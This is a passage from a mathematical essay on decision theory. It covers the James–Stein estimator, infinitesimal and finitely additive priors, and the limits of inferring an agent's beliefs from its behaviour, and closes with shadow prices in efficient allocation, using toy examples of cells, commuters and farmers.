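Now suppose the cell measures ten unrelated chemicals, each with independent noise of variance 1, and its payoff is minus the total squared error. The obvious rule is to report each reading unchanged. Statisticians call this rule the sample mean, because each reading may itself be an average of several measurements. Each reading has an expected squared error of 1, so the total is 10 whatever the true levels are. The sample mean is the generalised Bayes rule for the flat prior and the limit, as *k* grows, of the Bayes-optimal rules that multiply each reading by *k*²/(*k*² + 1).

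Charles Stein proved in 1956 that the sample mean is nevertheless dominated when there are three or more levels to estimate. The James–Stein estimator, which he published with Willard James in 1961, multiplies every reading by 1 − 8/*S*, where *S* is the sum of the squares of the ten readings and 8 is the number of levels minus two. If *S* is 20, for example, the estimate of each level is 60% of its reading.

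To find its expected error, note that it subtracts 8*x*ᵢ/*S* from the reading *x*ᵢ. The squares of these ten corrections add up to 64/*S*. Expanding the squared error therefore gives

10 − 2 E[sum of (noise in *x*ᵢ) × 8*x*ᵢ/*S*] + 64 E[1/*S*],

where E stands for the expected value. For normal noise of variance 1, the expected product of the noise and a function of the reading equals the function's expected slope. The slope of 8*x*ᵢ/*S* is 8/*S* − 16*x*ᵢ²/*S*², and the ten slopes add up to 80/*S* − 16/*S* = 64/*S*. The expected error is therefore

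10 − 128 E[1/*S*] + 64 E[1/*S*] = 10 − 64 E[1/*S*].

This is below 10 whatever the true levels are. If they are all zero, E[1/*S*] is 1/8 and the error is 2. If their squares add up to 100, the error is about 9.4. The guarantee covers only the total error, so the estimate of a single unusual level may get worse.

The reading for one chemical should affect the estimate for another because noise inflates the readings as a group. On average, the sum of the squared readings exceeds the sum of the squared true levels by 10. The flat prior implies the opposite: given the readings, the sum of the squared true levels is on average 10 more than the sum of the squared readings. Shrinking the readings towards any fixed point, not just zero, would beat the sample mean.

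For finitely many states, the proof that a full-support prior guarantees admissibility compares overall expected payoffs. The flat prior gives weight to every region, but it makes the overall expected error of both estimators infinite, so the argument fails under it. Normal priors allow a comparison, and the table shows the overall expected errors under normal priors with mean 0.

| Standard deviation of the prior (*k*) | Sample mean | James–Stein estimator | Bayes-optimal rule |
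|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 9.2 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.92 | 9.90 |

The sample mean falls short of the best rule by 10/(*k*² + 1), which tends to zero as *k* grows. But the prior probability of any bounded region shrinks much faster, in proportion to 1/*k*¹⁰. The overall shortfall can therefore be tiny even if the shortfall is large in the region where the true levels lie. This is why a limit of Bayes-optimal rules can be inadmissible.

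In Blyth's method, statisticians use the same comparison to prove that a rule is admissible. When expected payoffs are continuous, a rule that dominates another is better by some fixed margin throughout a small region. Its overall advantage is then at least that margin times the region's probability. So a rule is admissible if, along some sequence of priors, its shortfall shrinks to zero faster than the probability of every such region. With one level to estimate, the shortfall shrinks like 1/*k*² and the probability like 1/*k*, so reporting the reading is admissible. With two levels, both shrink like 1/*k*². Reporting the readings is still admissible, but the proof needs a different sequence of priors.

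### Infinitesimal probabilities

Duanmu and Roy replace the sequence of priors with a single prior in a larger number system, which contains infinitesimals and infinitely large numbers. Their result concerns extended admissibility, which is weaker than admissibility. A rule is extended admissible if no available rule beats it by at least some fixed positive margin, however small, in every state. The sample mean is extended admissible even in ten dimensions. A rule that beat it by a fixed margin in every state would also beat it by at least that margin on average under every normal prior, but the most any rule can gain under such a prior is 10/(*k*² + 1), which approaches zero as *k* grows.

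"On Extended Admissible Procedures and Their Nonstandard Bayes Risk" proves that a rule is extended admissible exactly when some prior, possibly with infinitesimal probabilities, puts it within an infinitesimal of the best overall expected payoff. The theorem doesn't assume compactness or continuity, but payoffs must be bounded above and expected payoffs must be finite. The rule is compared with ordinary rules and mixtures of finitely many of them.

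One direction has a short proof. If another rule were better by a fixed margin in every state, it would be better by that margin under any prior, and the margin is not infinitesimal.

The other direction uses nonstandard analysis, a branch of mathematical logic in which suitably stated theorems about ordinary numbers carry over to a larger system. One set in that system contains every ordinary state but obeys the same rules as a finite set, so the separating hyperplane theorem applies to payoff vectors with one entry for each member of the set. For each whole number *n*, no available rule beats an extended admissible rule by 1/*n* in every state. So for each finite collection of rules, a hyperplane separates the payoffs attainable by mixing them from the payoffs that are better than the extended admissible rule's by 1/*n* in every state. Another principle of the larger system, saturation,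 gives a single hyperplane that works for all the collections and all *n* at once. Its weights cannot be negative, for the same reason as in the finite proof, and rescaling them gives a prior. Under this prior, the rule's shortfall is at most 1/*n* for every *n*, and so at most infinitesimal.

For the sample mean, one such prior is normal with an infinitely large standard deviation. For the cell that always keeps its readiness at 0, one such prior puts all its probability on a single positive infinitesimal value of *t*.

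The theorem covers the dominated sample mean, so it does not characterise admissibility, though the later result on full-support infinitesimal priors does. In the same paper, Duanmu and colleagues show that a version of Blyth's method with infinitesimal priors can in principle be used to prove any admissible rule admissible. They use it to show that a standard estimator for combining two samples of unknown precision is admissible within a certain class of unbiased estimators.

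*Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser 2022) applies the approach to worst cases. It recalls a textbook example that amounts to a contest to name the higher whole number, where the state is the opponent's number. Under any ordinary prior, the agent can name a number high enough to win almost certainly. But for any rule the agent uses, even a randomised one, there is a state in which the agent almost certainly loses. So every ordinary prior is more favourable to the agent than the worst case. A prior concentrated on an infinitely large number is as unfavourable as the worst case, because every ordinary rule almost certainly loses under it. The paper proves that every decision problem has an infinitesimal prior that is as unfavourable as the worst case.

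Schervish and colleagues instead relax a rule of probability. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, meaning that the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Finitely additive probabilities must obey this rule only for finitely many events, so they allow a uniform distribution over the whole numbers, with probability zero for each number. If priors and randomisation may both be finitely additive, and payoffs are bounded above, then every decision problem has a minimal complete class made up of Bayes-optimal rules. In the forecasting example, the forecaster can then randomise so that the forecast is certain to be above one half but closer to it than any given distance, which attains the missing limit.

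Such probabilities can behave strangely. Suppose someone picks two whole numbers independently, each from a uniform distribution of this kind. Given the value of either number, the other is certain to be larger.

### Ascribing beliefs without an ordinary prior

An observer who infers a cell's beliefs from its behaviour may therefore recover something other than an ordinary probability distribution. Under every normal prior in the sequence, the cell that reports its reading of one chemical should shrink that reading a little, but it does not. The flat prior fits the behaviour exactly, but it does not give a probability that the level is between 0 and 1. It only gives this range the same weight as the range from 1 to 2. The normal prior with an infinitely large standard deviation does give a probability, but an infinitesimal one, as it does for every bounded range.

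After the reading, the ascribed beliefs are less strange. The flat prior yields an ordinary normal distribution centred on the reading, and the infinitesimal prior yields a distribution infinitely close to that one. The observer can therefore say what the cell acts as if it believed after the reading, even without an ordinary account of what it believed before.

The different constructions can also ascribe different beliefs to the cell. An infinitesimal prior can justify keeping readiness at 0 by making the cell certain of one particular value of *t*. Duanmu and Roy show that an improper prior that spreads its weight over all possible values, in proportion to 1/*t*², justifies the same behaviour.

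One could avoid these objects by assuming that the chemical's level lies within known limits. The set of states is then compact, and Duanmu and Roy prove that, if expected payoffs are also continuous, the extended admissible rules are exactly the Bayes-optimal rules under ordinary priors. But a cell that reports its raw reading will then sometimes report an impossible level. Replacing each impossible report with the nearest possible level would reduce the expected error in every state, so the cell's rule is dominated and has no implied prior. With unlimited levels, the same behaviour was admissible and fitted a flat prior. So whether the observer ascribes a very vague prior to the cell or none depends on which levels they count as possible.

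## What an implied prior shows about an agent

Wald's theorem shows only that a suitable prior exists. To conclude that a cell believes sugar is common, an observer has to argue in steps:

1. The observer has correctly listed the possible states, the available rules and the payoffs.
2. None of those rules, mixtures included, dominates the one the cell follows.
3. So the cell's rule is Bayes-optimal under some prior.
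4. So the cell believes what that prior says.

With finitely many states, observations and actions, (3) follows from (1) and (2) by the theorem. The other steps are harder to defend. Several priors may fit the same behaviour, a mistake about payoffs changes which ones fit, and a long enough list of states makes (2) true of nearly anything. Even if only one prior fits, the cell may have arrived at its rule without using that prior.

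### How closely behaviour fixes the prior

The cell that follows its signal is Bayes-optimal under every prior from 1/13 to 4/7, a wide range because the signal has only two values. Suppose a better sensor has four readings, which are 4 times, twice, half and a quarter as likely when sugar is present as when it is absent. Making the enzyme is worthwhile when the odds of sugar are at least 1 to 3. If the cell makes it only after the strongest reading, then 4 times its prior odds must be at least 1/3, and twice its prior odds must be at most 1/3. Its prior is therefore between 1/13 and 1/7 (about 8% to 14%). With a continuous reading, the cell's threshold can determine the prior exactly. A cell that starts making the enzyme at a reading 3 times as likely with sugar as without it must have prior odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 10%.

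An experimenter who can vary the payoffs can get the same precision from the crude sensor. Suppose the loss from a wasted enzyme stays at 2 while the gain from a useful one rises, and the cell begins to ignore negative signals when the gain reaches 18. A negative signal divides the odds of sugar by 4, so at that point (prior odds ÷ 4) × 18 = 2. The prior odds are therefore 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

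*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) traces this approach to belief to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Savage, who hoped to identify a person's probabilities from their choices. In one version, the person chooses between a prize if it rains tomorrow and the same prize if a red ball is drawn from an urn. The share of red balls at which the person is indifferent is their probability of rain. The experimenter doesn't need to know how much the person wants the prize, but the person must value it equally on a rainy day and a dry one.

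Giving an agent finer choices cannot reveal opinions that make no difference to its behaviour. If the salt in a neighbouring pond affects neither a cell's payoffs nor its signal, the cell's decision rule is consistent with any probability that the pond is salty.

### Probabilities and stakes

Now suppose sugar is worth twice as much to the cell, so making the enzyme when sugar is present yields 12 instead of 6. Making it is then worthwhile if the probability of sugar is at least 1/7, instead of 1/4, and the priors that justify following the signal run from 1/25 to 2/5. A cell with a prior of one half should follow its signal under the old payoffs and always make the enzyme under the new ones. If a cell follows its signal under both, its prior is between 1/13 and 2/5.

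In general, following the signal is optimal when

1/4 ≤ (prior odds of sugar) × (gain ÷ cost) ≤ 4,

where the gain is the payoff from a useful enzyme and the cost is the loss from a wasted one. The behaviour constrains only the product. An observer who overestimates the gain by a factor of two will underestimate the odds by the same factor.

Baccelli shows how far the problem extends. Let π be a full-support prior, let *v* be a rule's payoff vector, and let ρ be any other full-support prior. Then

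π₁v₁ + … + πₖvₖ = ρ₁(π₁/ρ₁)v₁ + … + ρₖ(πₖ/ρₖ)vₖ.

An agent with the prior ρ ranks all rules exactly as an agent with the prior π does if its payoffs in each state *i* are πᵢ/ρᵢ times the other agent's. For example, suppose one cell has a 25% prior for sugar, and making the enzyme pays 6 if sugar is present and −2 if it is absent. Another cell has a 50% prior, with payoffs of 3 and −3. The two cells behave identically, so an observer can't distinguish them by their choices among rules.

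Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, because the same outcome may be worth more in one state than in another. Baccelli illustrates it with exchange rates, following a 1990 paper by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane. Suppose a dollar will buy one euro if some event happens and half a euro if it doesn't, and a bettor is indifferent between winning two dollars if it happens and winning two dollars if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same either way infers that the event has a probability of 1/2 for the bettor. But in euros, the same bets pay two euros if the event happens and one euro if it doesn't, so an observer who assumes that a euro is worth the same either way infers a probability of 1/3.

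Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from choices, and it seems to yield a unique prior. Baccelli quotes the economist Edi Karni as saying that this uniqueness depends on "the convention that the utility function be state-independent". Savage's axioms do not imply this convention, and we cannot test it by observing choices.

An observer who uses Wald's theorem has an answer, since Wald's problems include the payoffs. A biologist can grow cells with and without sugar and measure the enzyme's effects without looking at any cell's choices. But the biologist has to measure the right quantity. Suppose the payoffs of 6 and −2 are amounts of energy, and a unit of energy does twice as much for a cell's survival when there is no sugar. The survival payoffs are then in the ratio 6 to −4, and following the signal fits priors from 1/7 to 8/11. Measuring survival instead of energy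 would avoid this mistake, though the biologist would still be assuming that survival is the right goal to ascribe to the cell.

Economists have tried to separate probabilities from stakes by using evidence beyond ordinary choices. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) adds the preferences that a person would have if the states had certain hypothetical probabilities. Since the theorist supplies those probabilities, he can infer the stakes from these preferences, and then infer the person's actual probabilities from the stakes and the person's actual preferences. According to *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, the inferred probabilities can still depend on which hypothetical ones the theorist supplies, although another set of axioms, by Karni and Schmeidler, yields a unique answer. *An expected utility theory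 for state-dependent preferences* (2016) derives a unique probability from a second set of preferences, over lotteries that determine both the state and the prize. These methods suit people but not cells, which cannot consider hypothetical chances.

Another approach, which Baccelli associates with the economist Jacques Drèze, applies to agents that can influence which state occurs. Suppose a cell that always makes the enzyme could raise the probability of sugar by one percentage point by swimming elsewhere. With payoffs of 6 and −2 the move is worth 0.08, and with payoffs of 3 and −3 it is worth 0.06, so an observer can tell the two descriptions apart by how much effort the cell will put into swimming. The observer still has to know how much the cell expects swimming to help, which is another belief. Baccelli argues that the assumptions behind this method also allow an observer to identify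 beliefs without it, but warns against concluding that this vindicates purely behavioural methods.

*Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that descriptions that predict the same choices need not be equally good, because they may still differ psychologically. If cells keep any record of how often they meet sugar, a recorded frequency of 25% differs from one of 50%, even if the cells behave the same way with either.

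### States that reward foolish behaviour

Suppose a cell responds to a positive signal by digesting its own DNA. In one possible state, an unseen experimenter rescues exactly the cells that do this and gives them more sugar than any other behaviour could bring. Any rule under which the cell digests its DNA less often does worse in that state, so no rule dominates the cell's. One can invent such a state for any response to any signal. If the list of states includes all of them, no rule is dominated and the theorem doesn't rule out any behaviour.

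When rewards are limited, a foolish act is still optimal only under an extreme prior. Suppose the cell loses 100 by digesting the DNA in ordinary states and gains 10 in the strange one. Digesting it is then optimal only if the strange state has a probability of at least 100/110, or about 91%, after the signal. The observer can say that the cell acts as if it were nearly certain of rescue, and that nothing in its history supports so high a probability. If the gain were 10,000, a probability of about 1% would be enough.

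The theorem rules out much more behaviour when the list of states is short. Suppose that sugar is either present or absent, and that a sensor has ten readings, each favouring sugar to a different known degree. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic rules for when a cell makes the enzyme. Only 11 are undominated: never making it, and the ten rules of making it whenever the evidence for sugar is at least as strong as a chosen reading. A cell that made the enzyme after weak evidence but not after strong evidence could do better in both states by shifting some production from the weak readings to the strong ones. But if the observer treats every possible sensor error as a separate state, as Demski does, all 1,024 rules are undominated.

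The observer therefore needs a reason, independent of the behaviour, for using the short list. Measurements of the ponds where the cell's ancestors lived would provide one, as would a laboratory procedure that presents only two conditions.

One can also restrict what the payoffs depend on. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* considers an agent that moves step by step, with no uncertainty, and values only the state it ends in. Suppose such an agent is a cell that could swim to any of three ponds at each step but always stays where it is. If it starts in the first pond, it ends there even though it could have reached the others, so the first pond must be at least as valuable as they are. The same is true of the second and third ponds, so all three must be equally valuable, and any behaviour would then be optimal. No preference about where to end up therefore explains why the cell stays put. A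 reward for each step spent still would explain it, which is why the restriction to final states matters.

The post uses this result to answer the complaint that anything maximises some utility function. According to the post, saying that something maximises utility has content once one specifies what the utility is about, especially if that lies well in the future. However, the theorem does not derive probabilities, and the post leaves deriving them together with the values for later work.

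### Priors that the agent does not use

An agent may have a prior that differs from the one its behaviour implies. For example, a cell could keep an accurate record showing that sugar is present 5% of the time, but still always make the enzyme. According to that record, always making the enzyme has an expected payoff of −1.6, while never making it has an expected payoff of 0. Yet always making the enzyme is undominated, because no other rule does as well when sugar is present. The cell's behaviour implies a prior probability of at least 4/7 that sugar is present. An agent can therefore avoid dominated rules without maximising expected payoff under the probabilities it already has.

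A reader's comment on *Complete Class* distinguishes rationalising a choice from generating it. The comment's example is Nash bargaining, in which two parties choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains. This outcome also maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, but one can calculate the weights only after finding the outcome.

*Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* (Kuzmics, 2017) shows that someone who follows Wald's approach always chooses as if maximising expected utility under some prior. This is true even if they use Wald's minimax rule, which does not use a prior, and their preferences do not fit any prior.

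The commuter example shows that such a prior may reveal little about anyone's opinion. Cycling has a utility of 0 in the sun and −8 in the rain, transit −2 and −5, and driving −5 and −3. To get the best worst case, the commuter takes transit with probability 40% and drives with probability 60%, which gives an expected utility of −3.8 in either weather. This mixture maximizes overall expected utility only if the probability of sun is 40%. If a strike stops transit, the commuter gets the best worst case by cycling with probability 20% and driving with probability 80%, which gives −4 in either weather. This new mixture maximizes overall expected utility only if the probability of sun is 50%. The strike has therefore changed the commuter's implied prior about the weather, although the commuter has learned nothing about the weather.

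An observer can check whether an ascribed prior does more than redescribe a single decision by watching the agent choose from several sets of options. It does if the same prior fits all the choices, including those the observer did not use to find it. No single prior would fit all of the minimax commuter's choices.

### Ambiguity, coins and commitment

Many people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. Economists call this ambiguity aversion and often explain it with models in which the agent has no single prior. Kuzmics's result seems to make these models unnecessary, but the result depends on whether people can randomise and when they evaluate their options.

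*Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) explains the role of randomisation with a variant of an example by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn contains 49 white balls and 51 black ones. A second urn contains 100 balls, each white or black, in unknown proportions. A person can bet on white from the first urn or on either colour from the second, always for the same prize. Betting on the first urn gives a 49% chance of winning. No prior about the second urn justifies this choice, because under any prior, at least one of the two bets on the second urn has a 50% chance or better.

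Neither bet on the second urn is better than the bet on the first urn for every possible mix of balls. But as Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961, tossing a fair coin to choose between the two gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the second urn contains. The bet on the first urn is therefore dominated once the coin is available. The usual models of ambiguity aversion rule out choosing an option when another single option is better in every state. So the only choices they can explain that ordinary expected utility can't are those dominated by a mixture of options but not by any single option.

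In *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability*, Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2016) study choices where the agent can't toss a coin to decide between actions. They call an action justifiable if it is the best one under some prior, given the person's attitudes to risk and ambiguity. One of their examples has two states and three actions, with payoffs of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/3, 1/3). An ambiguity-neutral person never chooses the third action, because under any prior one of the other two has an expected payoff of at least 1/2.

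In this model, an ambiguity-averse person has a prior but applies a concave function to the payoff of each state before averaging. In the example, the function raises payoffs to the power 1/θ, where a higher θ means more ambiguity aversion. With equal probabilities, each of the first two actions is worth as much as a certain payoff of (1/2)^θ. When θ exceeds about 1.58, this is below 1/3, and the third action becomes justifiable. The first two remain justifiable for someone who is nearly certain of the state in which they pay. Battigalli and colleagues prove that, in this model, more ambiguity aversion never makes an action unjustifiable and may make others justifiable. When it does, an observer who knows only the person's attitudes can rule out fewer actions.

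The result does not extend to a person who judges each action by its worst payoff among the states they consider possible. In the first model, equal probabilities justify an added action with payoffs of (2/7, 6/7) at every degree of ambiguity aversion. This person never takes it, because the safe action's 1/3 is better than 2/7 if both states are possible, and some other action pays 1 if only one is possible.

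The two lines of work agree once the agent in the example can randomize. Choosing between (1, 0) and (0, 1) by a fair coin toss gives an expected payoff of 1/2 in each state, which dominates the safe action's 1/3. The worst-case chooser can do better by taking the added action with probability 7/11 and (1, 0) with probability 4/11, which gives an expected payoff of 6/11 in each state.

But a coin helps only if the person values the mixture before the toss and then sticks to the result. After the toss, a sufficiently ambiguity-averse person holds either (1, 0) or (0, 1), values it at less than 1/3, and wants to switch to the safe action. Someone who foresees this switch gains nothing from tossing the coin.

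Greinecker and Kuzmics show that commitment can matter even without randomization. In their simplest example, an asset will be worth either 1 or −1, and a trader can buy or sell at most one unit. Suppose the trader considers every probability from 25% to 75% that the asset will be worth 1, and judges each trade by its lowest expected payoff across those probabilities. At a known price between −0.5 and 0.5, the trader stays out of the market because buying and selling both have a negative expected payoff in the worst case.

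Now suppose the trader must place an order before learning the price, which is equally likely to be −0.3 or 0.3 whatever the asset is worth. An order to buy at −0.3 and sell at 0.3 has an expected profit of 0.3 in both states. If the asset is worth 1, for example, buying earns 1.3 and selling loses 0.7. The order therefore dominates staying out. The uncertain price serves the same purpose as the coin. Once the price is known, however, the trader would want to cancel the order.

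Greinecker and Kuzmics prove a general version, in which every undominated order is optimal under some prior, given the trader's attitude to risk. If the trader starts from a closed convex set of priors, the implied prior can be chosen from that set. An observer might then ascribe a belief of exactly 40% to a trader who believes only that the probability lies between 25% and 75%.

The choice of states matters here too. In an appendix, Greinecker and Kuzmics allow any relation between the price and the asset's final value. Refusing to trade at every price between −1 and 1 then has an implied prior, under which the asset's expected value given each price equals that price.

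If evolution has fixed a cell's rule in advance, the cell resembles the trader who places an order, and the theorem applies to its whole rule. The theorem applies less easily to an agent that reconsiders after each observation, because the agent's successive choices may form a rule that it would have rejected at the start.

### Preferences with gaps

Wald's payoffs are numbers, so the theorem assumes that an agent can compare any two outcomes within a state and that these comparisons are transitive. Some agents may not meet this assumption. For example, someone may prefer neither of two jobs to the other, and still prefer neither after one employer offers slightly more money. This person is not indifferent between the original offers, because an indifferent person would then prefer the job with the raise. These preferences cannot be represented by giving each job a single number. The theorem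 therefore cannot show that every agent that avoids dominated choices must maximise expected payoff.

A gap in someone's preferences also doesn't have to harm them. Suppose the person gives up the first job for the second, and is then offered the first job at lower pay. Accepting would leave them worse off than if they had never moved. They can avoid this by refusing anything they like less than an option they have already turned down.

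Demski sketches in *Complete Class* how the theorem could start from weaker premises, with only a ranking of the options in each state instead of payoffs. To obtain numbers from rankings, von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed independence, the condition that an agent that prefers A to B should also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. Demski derives this condition by treating the coin as part of the state. The first toss is better if the coin lands on the side that gives A or B, and the two are the same if it lands on the other side, so the second toss is dominated. A theorem by Marcus Pivato would remove the assumption that no outcome is infinitely better than another, but it would also allow infinite utilities. The agent must still rank everything within a state, so the sketch does not deal with gaps like those in the job example.

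It is less of a problem if an agent cannot compare some whole rules with each other. Greinecker and Kuzmics's theorem allows overall preferences to be incomplete or intransitive, as long as the agent maximises expected utility when all the chances are known and respects statewise dominance. For example, an agent might prefer one order to another only when every prior in some set favours it. The agent would then be unable to rank many pairs of orders, but any order it chose would still have an implied prior.

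If the gaps concern outcomes within a state, part of the proof still holds. Suppose a cell cares about energy and safety but has no fixed rate for exchanging them. We can list both quantities for every state and apply the separating hyperplane theorem to the longer list, which gives each quantity in each state a weight. The weights do not separate into a prior and an exchange rate unless the exchange rate is the same in every state. Adding up the weights in each state does not give a prior either, because the totals depend on the units used for energy and safety.

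An April 2026 post, *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, criticises the complete class theorem for assuming a utility function and tries to derive one from how an agent would choose its successor. Its first assumption, which it calls consequentialism, is that the agent's choice depends only on the ordered list of lotteries available to it. Its second, reflective stability, is that if some candidate successor would get the same results as the agent in every situation, the agent's choice leads to the same results as choosing that candidate would.

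The example of a leader who always picks the first option on any list shows how the assumptions work together. In one of two equally likely situations, the list has an apple and then bread, and in the other the order is reversed. A successor who follows the same rule as the leader would have an even chance of getting the apple or the bread, while a rival who always picks the apple would be certain to get it. If the like-minded successor is first on the list of candidates, the leader picks that person, as stability requires.

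The second situation could instead offer only apples. A like-minded successor would then get an apple for certain, while a rival who picks bread whenever possible would have an even chance of bread or an apple. If the rival is listed first, the leader sees the same list of lotteries as before, with the even chance first and the certain apple second, but stability now requires the second option. Since a consequentialist's choice depends only on the list, this leader cannot be reflectively stable.

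The post generalises this argument to show that such an agent never moves towards an outcome in one situation and away from it in another. The separating hyperplane theorem then implies that the agent always maximises some direction in the space of lotteries, and this direction gives the agent's utilities. If two lotteries tie, further directions break the tie. The post also proves the converse, that agents of this kind are reflectively stable.

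This answers part of the objection, because the argument doesn't assume complete preferences. But the first assumption excludes the person who refuses anything worse than an option they have turned down, since that person's choice depends on past options as well as current ones. The theorem also takes the probabilities in the lotteries as given, so it supplies a utility function for an agent that already knows the chances and implies nothing about the agent's prior.

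### Inferring people's priors in neuroscience

Neuroscientists make a similar inference when they infer people's expectations from their responses in experiments. For example, an experimenter might time people's answers as they learn which sounds go with which images. One method combines two models. A perceptual model describes how a person updates beliefs about hidden causes from what they see and hear. A response model describes how those beliefs, together with a loss function, lead to a response. By assuming that people respond optimally given their beliefs and losses, the experimenter can calculate how probable the observed responses would be under different priors and loss functions, then apply Bayes' rule to infer which combination the person probably has.

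By Wald's theorem, if the losses are known, every undominated way of responding in a finite experiment is optimal under some prior. Assuming that a person responds optimally is therefore less demanding than it looks, because someone with an unusual prior can respond strangely and still be optimal. For the same reason, finding a prior that fits a person's responses is weak evidence that the person has it. The experimenter has to show that the prior also predicts responses that were not used to fit it.

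The experimenter does not know the losses either, since people in a reaction-time task differ in how much they mind being slow and how much they mind being wrong. A person who answers "yes" quickly after a certain sound may think the matching image is very likely, or may care little about wrongly answering "yes". The experimenter can separate these explanations by changing the penalty for a wrong "yes" by a known amount while keeping the frequency of the images the same. If the inferred prior changes when the penalty does, it probably reflects some of the person's preferences as well as their beliefs.

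## Efficient allocation and shared trade-off rates

Wald's theorem treats a system as one decision-maker with one rule. But many systems have parts that share resources, and an observer may know more about how the parts divide their work than about how the whole responds to evidence. A result from economics applies to such systems. If several subsystems jointly produce several goods and the totals are Pareto-efficient, under suitable conditions one set of implied prices fits them all. Where trade-off rates are exact, every subsystem gives up the same amount of one good to produce one more unit of another.

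John Wentworth introduces the idea in *What's A "Market"?* with two farmers. Alice's land can yield 5 tons of apples or 1 ton of bananas, and Bob's can yield 5 tons of apples or 20 tons of bananas. Either can also grow a proportional mix. For each extra ton of apples, Alice gives up 0.2 tons of bananas and Bob gives up 4. If both are growing some of each, Alice can grow one more ton of apples and Bob one less. Together they then have the same amount of apples and 4 − 0.2 = 3.8 more tons of bananas, so the original totals were inefficient.

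### Two parts and two goods

The farmers' rates never change, so they gain by shifting production until one of them has nothing left to shift. With diminishing returns, the rates change along the way and can meet. Suppose a bacterial colony has two parts, A and B, which make a digestive enzyme and a protective slime for the whole colony. Each part has one unit of effort. If it puts effort *e* into the enzyme and the rest into slime, it produces these amounts:

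| | Enzyme | Slime |
|---|---|---|
| Part A | 2√*e* | √(1 − *e*) |
| Part B | √*e* | 2√(1 − *e*) |

If both parts split their effort evenly, the colony gets about 2.12 units of each good. At that point, A gives up slime at a rate of 0.5 units per extra unit of enzyme, and B gives it up at a rate of 2. Suppose A makes 0.01 more enzyme and B makes 0.01 less. A then makes about 0.005 less slime and B makes about 0.02 more, so the colony has more slime and the same amount of enzyme. The colony can make such gains until the two rates are equal.

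| Allocation | A's effort on enzyme | B's effort on enzyme | Total enzyme | Total slime | A's rate | B's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even splits | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.12 | 2.12 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Efficient, equal prices | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 1 | 1 |
| Efficient, enzyme twice the price | 0.94 | 0.5 | 2.65 | 1.66 | 2 | 2 |

Neither efficient allocation dominates the other. The colony has a range of efficient allocations, each with its own trade-off rate, just as the cell has several admissible rules with different implied priors.

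### Two proofs

The exchange argument shows that unequal rates leave room for improvement. Lagrange multipliers show where the common rate comes from. Let *a* and *b* be the effort that A and B put into the enzyme, and let *S* be the total slime in some efficient allocation. That allocation must yield as much enzyme as possible for this amount of slime, so *a* and *b* maximise 2√*a* + √*b* while keeping total slime at *S*. Lagrange's method adds the slime constraint to the objective, multiplied by an unknown number λ:

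2√*a* + √*b* + λ[√(1 − *a*) + 2√(1 − *b*) − *S*].

At an optimum where both parts make both goods, the derivatives with respect to *a* and *b* are zero, which gives

λ = 2√(1 − *a*)/√*a* and λ = √(1 − *b*)/(2√*b*).

The first expression is the amount of enzyme that A must give up for one more unit of slime, and the second is the corresponding amount for B. They are equal because the colony has only one slime constraint, and so only one λ. With more goods there are more multipliers, but every subsystem still faces the same ones. The method also covers networks in which one subsystem's output is another's input, as in *Price recursion is the rational theory of reward*.

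Economists call these multipliers shadow prices. Koopmans (1975), in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, credits the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich with attaching them to optimal production plans in 1939. He also credits Kantorovich with basing their existence on a separation theorem for convex sets, which doesn't require derivatives.

Suppose there are *m* subsystems, each with a convex set of possible outputs. The set of attainable totals is also convex, because averaging two totals amounts to averaging each subsystem's outputs. Let *y* = y₁ + … + yₘ be an efficient total, where yᵢ is the output of subsystem *i*. Because *y* is efficient, no attainable total is better in every good. As in the proof of Wald's theorem, a separating hyperplane then gives each good a non-negative weight, such that no attainable total has a higher weighted sum than *y*. If we treat the weights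 as prices, *y* is the most valuable total the system could produce.

Each subsystem must already be producing the most valuable output it can at the common prices. If one could produce something worth more than its yᵢ while the others' outputs stayed the same, the value of the total would rise, which is impossible. Where a subsystem's range of possible outputs has a smooth edge, its trade-off rate must therefore equal the ratio of the prices.

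Conversely, if the prices are all positive and every subsystem maximises the value of its own output, the total output is efficient, for the same reason that a rule optimal under a full-support prior is admissible. In the colony at equal prices, A's output is worth most at *a* = 0.8 and B's at *b* = 0.2. Together the two outputs are worth about 4.47, compared with 4.24 for the even splits.

### Corners and kinks

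Suppose Alice grows only apples and Bob only bananas, for a total of 5 tons of apples and 20 of bananas. Alice's choice maximises the value of her crop if a ton of apples is worth at least 0.2 tons of bananas, and Bob's does if it is worth at most 4. Any value from 0.2 to 4 therefore fits both choices. If Alice grew only bananas and Bob only apples, her choice would maximise value only if a ton of apples were worth at most 0.2 tons of bananas, and his only if it were worth at least 4. No value meets both conditions, and the resulting total of 5 tons of apples and 1 of bananas is inefficient because the first allocation yields as many apples and more bananas. A kink in a production curve also allows a range of values, because the trade-off rate just before the kink differs from the rate just after it.

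Koopmans (1951), in *Efficient Allocation of Resources*, analyses production as a set of separate activities, each of which turns inputs into outputs in fixed proportions at any scale. He shows that an allocation is efficient exactly when there are prices at which no activity makes a profit, every activity in use breaks even, any resource left partly unused has a price of zero, and every final good has a positive price.

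For example, suppose a ton of apples is worth two tons of bananas. Measured in tons of bananas, Alice's land is then worth 10 and Bob's 20. Growing apples on Alice's land breaks even, while growing bananas there loses 9. On Bob's land, growing bananas breaks even and growing apples loses 10.

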